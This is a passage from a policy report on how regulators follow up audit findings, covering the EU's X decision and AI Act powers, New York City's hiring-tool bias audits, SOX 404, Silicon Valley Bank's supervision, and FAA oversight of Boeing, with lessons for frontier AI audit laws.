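A favourable audit therefore gave X little protection. Following the auditor's advice might have helped more. FTI had recommended a better search function for the database, but X had refused while it waited for the Commission. Poor searchability was one of the Commission's objections.

The audits may have influenced other cases. In its audit rules, the Commission says audits can "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision" but are one source among several. By January 2026, KPMG had counted 58 requests for information, 15 investigations and three concluded cases. Officials could have used audits to decide which questions to ask, but outsiders would rarely know because the Commission generally keeps its evidence confidential, as *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains.

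The decision did put pressure on X to make changes. It gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The fine equals about 11% of the €1.05 billion in revenue that X's Irish company earned in 2024. The Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m* reports that the company intends to challenge the decision in court. On the day of the fine, the Commission also closed a case about TikTok's advertising database after TikTok promised changes (Chan, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*), and those promises are binding.

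The DSA makes better use of auditors once the Commission has found a breach of this kind. Under enhanced supervision, the platform must draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of whether it has carried out the plan. The auditor then checks a fix that a regulator has already demanded, so the platform can't respond to the audit by saying that it is waiting for the regulator's view.

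### The AI Act: powers to correct, but few required audits

The AI Act nearly reverses this arrangement by giving the Commission strong powers over general-purpose AI models, including the large models behind chatbots, without requiring an annual outside audit of their developers.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can enforce these requests under Article 101 by fining the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

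These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

Outside assessment comes mainly through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

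If an evaluator working under the code discovered that the virus filter from the earlier example was missing, that finding alone would not oblige the developer to install one. But if the Commission learned of the gap and its own evaluation raised serious concern, it could request the filter without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. A developer with $10 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to $300 million. With $10 million of business already at risk, it would install the $40 million filter if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 10%.

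The weak point is that even after an evaluator's report alerts the Commission to a systemic risk, officials have to build their own case before they can require the developer to reduce it. The two-year investigation of X suggests that this could take longer than a frontier model stays on the market.

### New York City: publication without a duty to change

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in New York City. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

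The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.6 ratio and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a rejected candidate could use the published ratio in a lawsuit.

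That possibility might persuade some employers to fix their tools, but it also gives them a reason not to publish their audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, much as a job applicant might. The students found audits at 18 employers, about 5%, and notices at 13.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which employers assess for themselves. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. An employer with an embarrassing impact ratio can therefore decide that its managers make the real decisions and post nothing, and outsiders can't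 distinguish it from an employer with no such software.

City officials did little to find out which companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints, but had received only two about these tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had itself checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

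New York City's penalties for using an unaudited hiring tool start at $500 and rise to $1,500. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year's use could cost an employer over $500,000. But candidates rarely know enough to complain, and an employer that expects no complaint can treat the expected penalty as almost nothing, whereas publishing an impact ratio that suggests bias creates an immediate legal risk.

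Illinois will probably do better at getting its audits published, because it will have only a few large developers to watch and a missing report will be obvious. But a developer there can ignore the recommendations in a published report, just as an employer that has posted a ratio of 0.6 can keep using its software.

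## Company accounts and banks: disclosed weaknesses and unresolved findings

American listed companies have been subject to a similar rule for two decades. Each year they must report serious weaknesses in their financial controls, but the section of law that requires the report does not require them to fix the weaknesses. Bank supervisors, by contrast, mostly keep their findings confidential but can order a bank to act on them. Under both systems, companies have left serious problems unfixed for years.

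### What section 404 asks for

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. One such check might be a rule that the employee who adds a supplier to the payment system can't also approve payments to it. Management must assess these controls every year and publish its conclusion. The outside auditor must also give its own opinion on them, though Congress has exempted smaller companies from this second requirement.

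Management can't call a company's controls effective if they have a material weakness. Mondaq's *SEC Administrative Proceedings Against Public Companies for Failure to Remediate Material Weaknesses* defines this as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or caught in time. The accounts may still be correct this year, just as the model with the missing virus filter may not have been misused yet.

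A company that reports a material weakness has done what section 404 requires, even if it reported the same weakness the year before.

Investors have good reason to read these reports. A study described by the American Accounting Association (2017) collected some 14,000 auditors' opinions on controls at large and mid-sized companies, then checked which companies turned out within three years to have committed fraud. Companies with material weaknesses had a higher risk of fraud that had not yet come to light. An investor who sees a material weakness may sell the shares, a lender may charge more, and a board may replace the finance chief. These reactions add to the commercial loss in the earlier condition for fixing a finding, and may well be enough to make many companies fix it. But the pressure probably fades when the same warning is repeated, because investors who have read it for eight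 years have already allowed for it in the share price.

### Four companies that kept reporting

The SEC (2019), the American securities regulator, announced settlements in January 2019 with four companies that had reported material weaknesses for seven to ten years in a row.

| Company | Annual reports with material weaknesses | Penalty | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grupo Simec | 10 (2008–2017) | $200,000 | Still under way at the settlement |
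| Lifeway Foods | 9 (2007–2015) | $100,000 | Complete by the end of 2017 |
| CytoDyn | 9 (2008–2016) | $35,000 | Complete by May 2017 |
| Digital Turbine | 7 (fiscal 2011–2017) | $100,000 | Complete by March 2018 |

CytoDyn printed nearly the same boilerplate for nine years in a row. Lifeway announced three restatements (corrections to accounts already published). Grupo Simec and Lifeway failed to complete management's own evaluation of controls in two of the years.

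In all four cases, the SEC relied on section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, an older provision that requires companies to maintain adequate accounting controls. It didn't accuse any of the companies of hiding a weakness, and Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Announces Enforcement Cases on Public Company Internal Controls* (2019) notes that it charged none of them with making false statements. Melissa Hodgman, an SEC enforcement official, said that "disclosure of material weaknesses is not enough without meaningful remediation".

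So these companies had a legal duty to repair their controls all along, under a different law, and their section 404 reports gave the SEC evidence that they had breached that duty. Enforcement got results. Grupo Simec made no significant progress until SEC staff contacted it, and the settlement required it to hire an independent consultant to make sure it finished the repairs. The other three had completed their repairs by the time they settled. But all four took months or years to finish after the SEC first contacted them, and they had been filing their admissions with the SEC for most of a decade.

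The penalties totaled $435,000 for 35 annual reports, or about $12,400 a report, which is less than a junior accountant's salary. A company that expected nothing worse would have saved money by leaving its controls as they were.

Illinois has no equivalent of section 13(b)(2)(B) for frontier developers. They must comply with their own frameworks, but have no general duty to maintain adequate safeguards. With such a duty, the attorney general could sue over the virus test that the developer had never promised, and the audit report would be useful evidence. Legislators would still have to define "adequate", which is harder for AI than for accounting, where auditors have had decades to agree on what good controls are.

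### When silence is safer

The four companies at least admitted their weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tried to find out how many companies do. This is difficult to measure because a company that doesn't report a weakness looks the same as one that has none. Rice and Weber therefore studied companies that later restated their accounts and that they could identify as having had weak controls when they published the wrong figures. They then checked whether those companies had disclosed the weaknesses in their section 404 reports at the time.

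Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported one fell over time.

Some weaknesses are hard to spot, but incentives also seem to have affected whether companies reported them. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, or if they paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the auditor or the management had recently changed. Market pressure encourages some companies to repair their controls, but it seems to discourage others from reporting weaknesses, because a company about to raise money has more to lose from bad news.

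Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement. Those companies may report their weaknesses more often or less often, and nobody has a good way to count them.

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, examined whether companies were penalized for not reporting weak controls. They studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, although 314 of the 525 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak. The researchers compared what happened to the two groups afterwards, allowing for the size and duration of the misreporting and the stock market's reaction.

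The companies that had given a warning generally fared worse. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*:

- SEC action against them was about 6% more likely;
- class action lawsuits were 5% to 10% more likely;
- a change of chief executive or finance chief within a year was 15% to 26% more likely;
- a change of auditor was 6% to 9% more likely.

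The evidence is weaker for SEC action than for the other penalties. But the general pattern held even among companies that showed signs of deliberately misstating their accounts, where one would most expect regulators to punish silence. The researchers' explanation is that managers can't plausibly deny knowing about a weakness they have already published.

This doesn't prove that a company is better off hiding its weaknesses, because the sample excludes companies that reported a problem, fixed it quickly and never had to restate their accounts. The companies in the sample that had warned investors about their controls still got their figures wrong, which is arguably worse than getting them wrong in ignorance. Penalizing them for that could encourage repairs. But the companies that had said nothing were penalized less, so a finance chief who suspects a weakness, and doubts that the company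 will pay to fix it, has a reason not to look very hard.

Frontier developers could face the same choice, since a written finding about the missing filter could be used against them in court. A developer could protect itself by installing the filter or, much more cheaply, by hiring an auditor who was likely to examine only the public chatbot.

A legislature could make that second course less attractive by penalizing clean reports that turn out to be false. Rice and colleagues want roughly this for section 404, although they concede that it would be difficult because judging whether controls work involves so much discretion. A legislature could also be more lenient with a developer that reports a problem and promptly fixes it. It could do both, and the evidence from company accounts suggests that a law that does neither will fail to reveal many of the problems it was meant to.

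### A year to fix it in private

Congress used a different method for the auditors themselves. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects an audit firm, its report may criticize the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains staff or reviews their work. Under section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB must keep those criticisms confidential if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the PCAOB can publish them.

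The PCAOB inspection process avoids some of the problems of section 404. A firm that admits to a weakness and repairs it avoids bad publicity, so it has less reason to hide the weakness from inspectors. It must also make the repair by a deadline and satisfy the PCAOB that the repair is complete.

The drawback is that clients and investors rely on the firm for a year without knowing about its problems. At the pace mentioned earlier, an AI developer could release three major models in that time, so a similar rule for frontier audits would need a much shorter deadline. Secrecy might be easier to justify for AI, though, since malicious users could also use an early report of a missing filter to find the weakness.

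Publication is also a weak threat if clients have no other auditor to switch to. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic staff, says the four largest firms perform 99.7% of audits of S&P 500 companies. A large company unhappy with one of them has at most three realistic alternatives, and may already use some of those firms for consulting work that would bar them from auditing it. There may be even fewer qualified auditors for frontier developers.

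The method also depends on a regulator willing to publish. The subcommittee's staff argue that the audit industry has undermined the PCAOB since its creation and that in practice auditors write their own standards. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the board was waiting for new leaders and probably a new agenda.

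### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Bank supervisors can penalize a bank for leaving problems unfixed, so they don't have to rely on embarrassment. When Federal Reserve examiners find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank is supposed to fix either kind. If it doesn't, supervisors can lower its ratings, negotiate an agreement with it, or issue a cease-and-desist order. The law, as set out in the Federal Register (2026), also provides for daily fines and lets the government end a bank's deposit insurance, which would put almost any bank out of business. The Illinois law provides no comparable powers.

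The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows how little these powers can achieve if supervisors are slow to use them. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited money faster than they spent it. It put most of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 its customers panicked and the bank failed, with about $212 billion of assets.

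The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review concluded that supervisors had identified some of the bank's main problems and then not done enough to make it fix them. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The review lists them with the dates on which they were issued:

| Subject | Open findings | Urgent ones among them | Oldest issued |
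|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and controls | 20 | 10 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity (having cash when depositors want it) | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Capital planning | 3 | 0 | August 2021 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |

Fifteen of the 31 unresolved findings had been open for more than a year. One that required "immediate" attention, on the bank's slowness to repair security vulnerabilities, had been open for 33 months, since June 2020. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to the bank since 2019, which implies that the bank had closed fewer than half.

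The bank's managers had little financial reason to hurry. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and the share price, not on any measure of risk, and the board often treated findings as a compliance exercise. In April 2022 the bank's models showed that it had breached its own limit on interest rate risk. Management changed the models' assumptions, which removed the breach without reducing the risk. Around the same time, it removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

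### Why the supervisors were late

The supervisors' response built up slowly:

- **November 2021.** They issue six findings on liquidity. They consider a poor rating for governance, but decide that they lack the evidence so soon after a satisfactory one.
- **May 2022.** They issue urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit.
- **August 2022.** They downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017. The new governance rating creates a presumption that they will take enforcement action, so they plan a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank undertakes to fix its problems.
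- **November 2022.** They issue their first formal finding on interest rate risk.
- **December 1, 2022.** Their staff warn senior officials that clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion so far that year.
- **March 9, 2023.** Depositors take out more than $40 billion in a day. Management expects to lose over $100 billion more the next morning.
- **March 10, 2023.** California closes the bank.

The Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) was a draft agreement between the bank, its parent company, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the California regulator. Officials worked on it for more than seven months but never delivered it.

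Drafting took so long partly because it had to involve lawyers and supervisors in Washington, supervisors in San Francisco and the California regulator. They also paused to consider whether upcoming examinations would give them something to add. San Francisco's staff needed Washington's approval to take enforcement action against a bank of this size.

Staff also told the reviewers that from about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticizing one. No written policy required this. In 2021 staff warned the bank to expect a memorandum on its information technology, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

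The bank's earlier good ratings made it harder to downgrade. In 2021, because the bank had outgrown the team that supervised regional banks, a new team for larger banks took over. The new team soon found serious weaknesses, but a downgrade would have contradicted colleagues who had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Supervisors had also been short of resources, and scheduled supervision of the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

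An earlier agreement might not have saved the bank. The draft agreement covered its board, risk management, technology, liquidity, outside suppliers and internal audit, but apparently didn't single out interest rate risk, which caused much of the damage. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* notes that the bank had only partly fixed weaknesses that supervisors found in its emergency funding plan in November 2021. The review concluded that better emergency funding would probably not have prevented the failure, but could have made it more orderly. It also noted that the causes of a single failure are very hard to separate.

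Even so, these supervisors had almost every power that critics of the FRONTIER Act's July text might want to give the Under Secretary, and they used few of them in time. They had a presumption in favour of enforcement, but no deadline for acting on it. The bill sets deadlines of days or weeks for developers and assessors, but none for the Under Secretary to respond to an assessment. A new power to order corrective action would be more useful if the Under Secretary had to decide by a fixed date whether to use it, and had to give reasons for doing nothing.

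### A clean audit two weeks before the failure

On February 24, 2023, 14 days before the bank failed, KPMG signed an unqualified audit opinion, the best kind, on the bank's accounts. KPMG concluded that the accounts fairly presented the bank's financial position and, in the assessment required by section 404, that its internal control over financial reporting was effective. At the time, the bank had 20 open findings from the Federal Reserve on its governance and controls.

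These judgements don't necessarily conflict. Controls over financial reporting are meant to ensure that the numbers are right, and a bank can accurately report a terrible bet. The accounts disclosed much of the problem. KPMG's lead audit partner told the Senate subcommittee's staff that assessing a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy" was not the firm's responsibility. KPMG was in much the same position as an auditor in Illinois who confirms that a developer follows a weak framework.

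KPMG did have to consider whether the bank was likely to stay in business for another year, and this part of its work is harder to defend. Bloomberg Government reports that KPMG reviewed 64 warning signs and initially decided that none applied. The subcommittee's staff counted at least six that KPMG knew about. KPMG conceded that it should have recorded the steep fall in the bank's share price, and called the omission a "documentation error". It disputes other points, including whether it should have worried about a $15 billion fall in the value of securities that the bank meant to hold to maturity. KPMG argued that those losses were temporary and didn't affect cash flows. That was true only if the bank never had to sell the securities, and a run could force it to sell.

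In April 2022 the Federal Reserve also warned KPMG that the bank's problems showed "foundational weaknesses", and in January 2023 it again raised concerns about the bank's internal audit department. KPMG replied that it hadn't relied on that department's information for more than three years. Avoiding that information was a sensible way to protect its own audit, but it did nothing to fix the department's problems.

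The subcommittee's staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards. Kris Bennatti, who runs the investment research firm Hudson Labs, thinks their report misunderstands what an audit is for, and notes that the bank set out its risks in its annual filing. An auditor's public warning that a bank may fail can start the run that makes it fail. This is a decent argument for leaving such warnings to supervisors, who can act in private, provided they do act.

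### Fewer findings, and more that banks may ignore

Since then, American supervisors have made it harder for examiners to issue a binding finding. The Federal Reserve changed its approach through internal guidance, which Guynn and Williams (2026) set out in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. A Federal Reserve document with the same title (2026) followed in September. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, adopted a regulation that took effect on November 2, 2026.

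Under the April version of the Federal Reserve's guidance, staff can issue a finding on safety grounds only if they show that the deficiency has already done significant harm to the bank's finances, or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to them without a timely repair. The regulation for the other two agencies covers practices that have caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to cause it. Breaking a banking law is enough by itself. Anything less serious becomes a "supervisory observation", which the bank has no duty to act on.

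Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) predicts that most findings will become observations, and says examiners can't escalate an observation merely because the bank ignored it. They can still take it into account when they set the bank's ratings, so an observation is slightly stronger than an auditor's recommendation in Illinois. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the FDIC is reviewing outstanding criticisms in two categories it has abolished, and will either convert them into findings under the new standard or close them.

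The OCC and FDIC argue that Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports their rule because it shows why examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. The bank's list of open findings gives them some support. At least 13 of the 31 findings were about technology, data or cybersecurity, while only seven were about liquidity or interest rates. A bank with 31 findings to fix may well start with the easy ones. Critics of the rule replied that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies said this didn't match their experience.

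Silicon Valley Bank is also a good example for the critics. Examiners noticed deficiencies in how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Until November 2022 they raised these deficiencies only as written advisories or spoken observations, which are close to what the new rules encourage for lesser problems. The bank was profitable, and examiners would have struggled to show in 2020 that significant harm was probable. By the time they could have shown it easily, the bank's securities had lost much of their value.

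The new guidance also changes how Federal Reserve supervisors confirm that a bank has fixed a problem. They should normally rely on the bank's internal auditors, unless they have judged those auditors ineffective. They should also close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, and issue a new finding if it doesn't. This should clear old findings faster. At Silicon Valley Bank, however, supervisors issued no finding on the overall effectiveness of internal audit until May 2022. Under the new guidance, they would probably have had to rely on the bank's auditors to confirm many fixes before then.

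A change at the Federal Reserve partly addresses the problem that Rice and colleagues found in company accounts. If a bank identifies a deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, Federal Reserve staff will normally treat the deficiency as an observation, even if it is serious enough for a formal finding. A bank that discloses a problem therefore gets milder treatment than one that waits for examiners to discover it. But the bank only has to start the repair to qualify, so supervisors will still need to check that it finishes.

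## Boeing: audits by a regulator that can limit production

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to let Boeing sell a design, expand a factory or deliver a finished plane. Like the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, it was slow to use its strongest powers. For years its inspectors recorded problems in Boeing's factories and accepted fixes that didn't last. After a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited how many of these planes Boeing could build each month until the company's quality control improved.

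### Certificates, directives and delegation

A plane needs three kinds of certificate before an airline can fly it, and the FAA can still order repairs afterwards.

| Tool | What it covers | What the FAA can require through it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of a model | Design changes before approval |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer's factories and quality system | A working quality system; permission to build a new model |
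| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft | Repairs before delivery |
| Airworthiness directive | Aircraft already in service | Inspections or repairs, before the next flight if necessary |

The FAA can force a manufacturer to make expensive changes by withholding a type certificate. Before the FAA (2026) approved the smallest MAX, the MAX-7, it spent almost a decade reviewing the plane and made Boeing redesign the engine's anti-ice system to stop it from overheating the engine inlet.

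To hold a production certificate, Boeing must run a quality system that the FAA has approved. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, describes this system as having 15 elements, including control of documents, tools and suppliers. FAA inspectors audit the factories for compliance with it.

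An inspector's finding usually binds Boeing because the company has broken a rule that already applied, not because the inspector wrote it down. For example, skipping a step in an approved procedure is a violation whether or not anyone notices. Under FAA policy, inspectors are then supposed to make sure Boeing corrects the violation and prevents it from recurring, and the FAA can seek penalties. An airworthiness directive is a true corrective order because it requires a particular inspection or repair, though it binds the airlines that fly the planes. Withholding a certificate is a power to stop, much like the release approval that the MONITOR Act would require for AI models.

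The FAA delegates some of this work to Boeing employees. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, introduced in 2009 partly to ease the FAA's workload, they can inspect planes and issue airworthiness certificates on its behalf. Boeing must leave these employees free from pressure, but it also pays them. FAA managers told the inspector general's staff that pressure is most likely at the final inspection, because Boeing can't deliver a plane without the certificate.

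### Promises and penalties before 2024

In December 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA cases, some about five years old. The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) describes most of them as "apparent failures of corrective action", so the FAA was already dealing with fixes that had not worked. Boeing paid $12 million and accepted up to $24 million in further penalties if it did not keep its promises over the next five years.

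Boeing promised to look for the root cause of every alleged violation, check within a year whether fixes that followed an FAA investigation were still working, and consider compliance when it evaluated managers. It couldn't appeal further penalties, but it could ask for a chance to correct a failure before paying, and the FAA could charge at most $12 million for each half of the five-year agreement. The public copy blacks out most of the numerical targets, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Boeing was meeting them.

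When the five years ended, the FAA (2021) charged Boeing $5.4 million, less than a quarter of the maximum. It said that Boeing had missed some targets and that some managers had not given compliance enough priority.

Two new 737 MAX planes had crashed during that period, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*. In both cases, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and its own engineers didn't fully understand the software when they approved the plane. A separate investigation by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight of the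 MAX.

The FAA grounded the MAX for nearly two years. In November 2019 it also stopped Boeing's employees from issuing airworthiness certificates for the plane, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of poor production quality. From then on, FAA inspectors had to approve every new aircraft of both types.

In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a further $1.21 million over two cases that included alleged pressure on its delegated staff. In May it agreed to pay at least $17 million, partly for installing equipment with unapproved sensors on 759 planes, according to the FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021). The FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) deferred another $10.2 million on condition that Boeing completed a list of corrective actions on time, an arrangement much like the one in 2015.

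These payments come to about $36 million, while the inspector general's report puts the losses from reworking defective 787s at more than $5.8 billion. Boeing therefore had a far stronger commercial reason than a legal one to build its planes properly, but it still failed to do so. After the 2024 accident, its finance chief admitted that for years the company had prioritized moving planes through the factory over "getting it done right". Managers get credit for meeting a delivery target right away, but the cost of a hidden defect may not appear for years. The condition for fixing a finding assumes that a company weighs such losses sensibly, which Boeing apparently did not do.

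### More than 300 audits

FAA policy required at least 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and inspectors did more than 300. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that longstanding production problems persisted anyway, mostly for mundane reasons.

Inspectors chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They seldom came unannounced or outside the weekday first shift, although Boeing did some tasks only on later shifts. The audit database recorded a process only if an inspector found a problem with it, so the FAA couldn't tell which of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes for the 737 and 787 it had checked.

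The follow-up to findings was often worse. Inspectors had to class each violation as isolated or systemic, and didn't require Boeing to look for the root cause of an isolated one. Of 107 violations related to inspection and testing at the 737 factory, they classed three as systemic. One of the violations they classed as isolated was a fault in work instructions that Boeing used on every plane.

FAA guidance also required tougher enforcement when a violation recurred. This rule was hard to apply because the software for managing violations had no easy way to identify repeats. The software also couldn't track the deadlines for Boeing's repairs or count the extensions Boeing had received. Inspectors relied on memory, spreadsheets and calendar reminders instead.

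The FAA also accepted some very weak explanations. At least three times, Boeing said the root cause of repeat violations at a supplier was "program mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". The FAA accepted this, and then accepted corrective actions that changed inspection procedures but did not address the supplier's culture.

The FAA could have made a better check by reviewing the inspections that Boeing's quality system requires when a factory starts making a part, which are meant to show that the process can produce the part correctly. It didn't require its inspectors to do this. For the 787, only one of seven fuselage sections had passed, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier didn't do the inspection until the 534th section it built. Seven sections are too few to prove much, but the records would have shown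 an auditor which sections to examine.

Self-reporting worked fairly well. Boeing disclosed about 63% of its nearly 1,100 violation cases in those three years. The FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations if a company reports them promptly, stops them and develops a lasting fix. This leniency seems valuable, because many of the companies with weak financial controls did not disclose those weaknesses. But leniency only gets problems reported, and someone still has to check that the fixes last.

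FAA inspection data show that the average number of problems per final 737 inspection rose by 0.091 a month from December 2020, a total increase of nearly three problems per plane by July 2023. Inspectors may have become stricter, which would explain some of the rise, but the data were hardly evidence of improvement. Yet by August 2023, FAA officials wanted to let Boeing's employees issue airworthiness certificates again because they believed quality was steadily improving. The FAA said it had criteria for returning this authority, but couldn't produce them when asked.

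### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the plane about two months earlier. Its workers had opened the plug to repair some rivets, then closed it without putting back the four bolts that hold it in place.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise workers well enough to follow its procedure for removing parts. That procedure should have produced a record of the removal, so that someone would check the bolts. According to the NTSB's *DCA24MA063 Board Meeting Summary* (2025), Boeing's trouble complying with the procedure had been documented for at least ten years. The FAA had accepted the corrective actions Boeing took, but they did not work.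 The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause.

The auditors had found this problem and the FAA had approved Boeing's response, but Boeing hadn't fixed the problem. By then the FAA had also taken back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, so only its own employees could issue one for a new MAX. That hadn't helped either, because an inspector at the end of the production line is unlikely to notice four bolts missing behind a finished cabin wall.

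### The audit, the plan and the cap

The FAA now moved quickly, issuing an emergency airworthiness directive on January 6 that grounded 171 planes. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the required inspection would take four to eight hours per plane. The planes stayed grounded much longer because the FAA first wanted data from 40 inspections and then a more thorough procedure, which it approved on January 24.

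The same day, the FAA (2024) announced that it would not let Boeing increase MAX production or open new production lines for the plane. The limit was 38 planes a month. The FAA said the limit would stay in place "until we are satisfied" that Boeing had resolved the quality control problems. It did not announce a defect rate or other numerical target for Boeing to meet, so the decision to lift the limit depended largely on the FAA's judgement.

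The FAA also audited Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, for six weeks. It published only the general subjects of its findings, such as parts handling and process control. Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024) reports that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, or 37%, and Spirit failed seven of 13, according to results the New York Times obtained. Fox Business' *Boeing failed 33 out of 89 audits during FAA examination* adds that Boeing had 97 points of noncompliance.

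The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan that addressed these findings, and Boeing presented it on May 30. According to the FAA's summary (2024), Boeing would simplify its work instructions, improve training, supervise suppliers more closely, do more internal audits and make it easier for employees to report problems. It also had to explain how it would measure whether each change was working. Many of these subjects had appeared in the 2015 agreement, but this time FAA leaders met Boeing every week to review its performance figures, and Boeing couldn't increase production until they were satisfied.

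The FAA also changed its own methods. A year after the accident, its administrator, Mike Whitaker, said the FAA had done an unprecedented number of unannounced audits. The agency agreed to all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations, including measurable criteria for returning certification work to Boeing.

### What Boeing got back, and when

| Date | What the FAA allowed |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Boeing issues some MAX and 787 airworthiness certificates, alternating weekly with the FAA |
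| October 17, 2025 | MAX production rises from 38 to 42 a month |
| May 2026 | MAX production rises to 47 a month |
| July 20, 2026 | Boeing may issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 planes |

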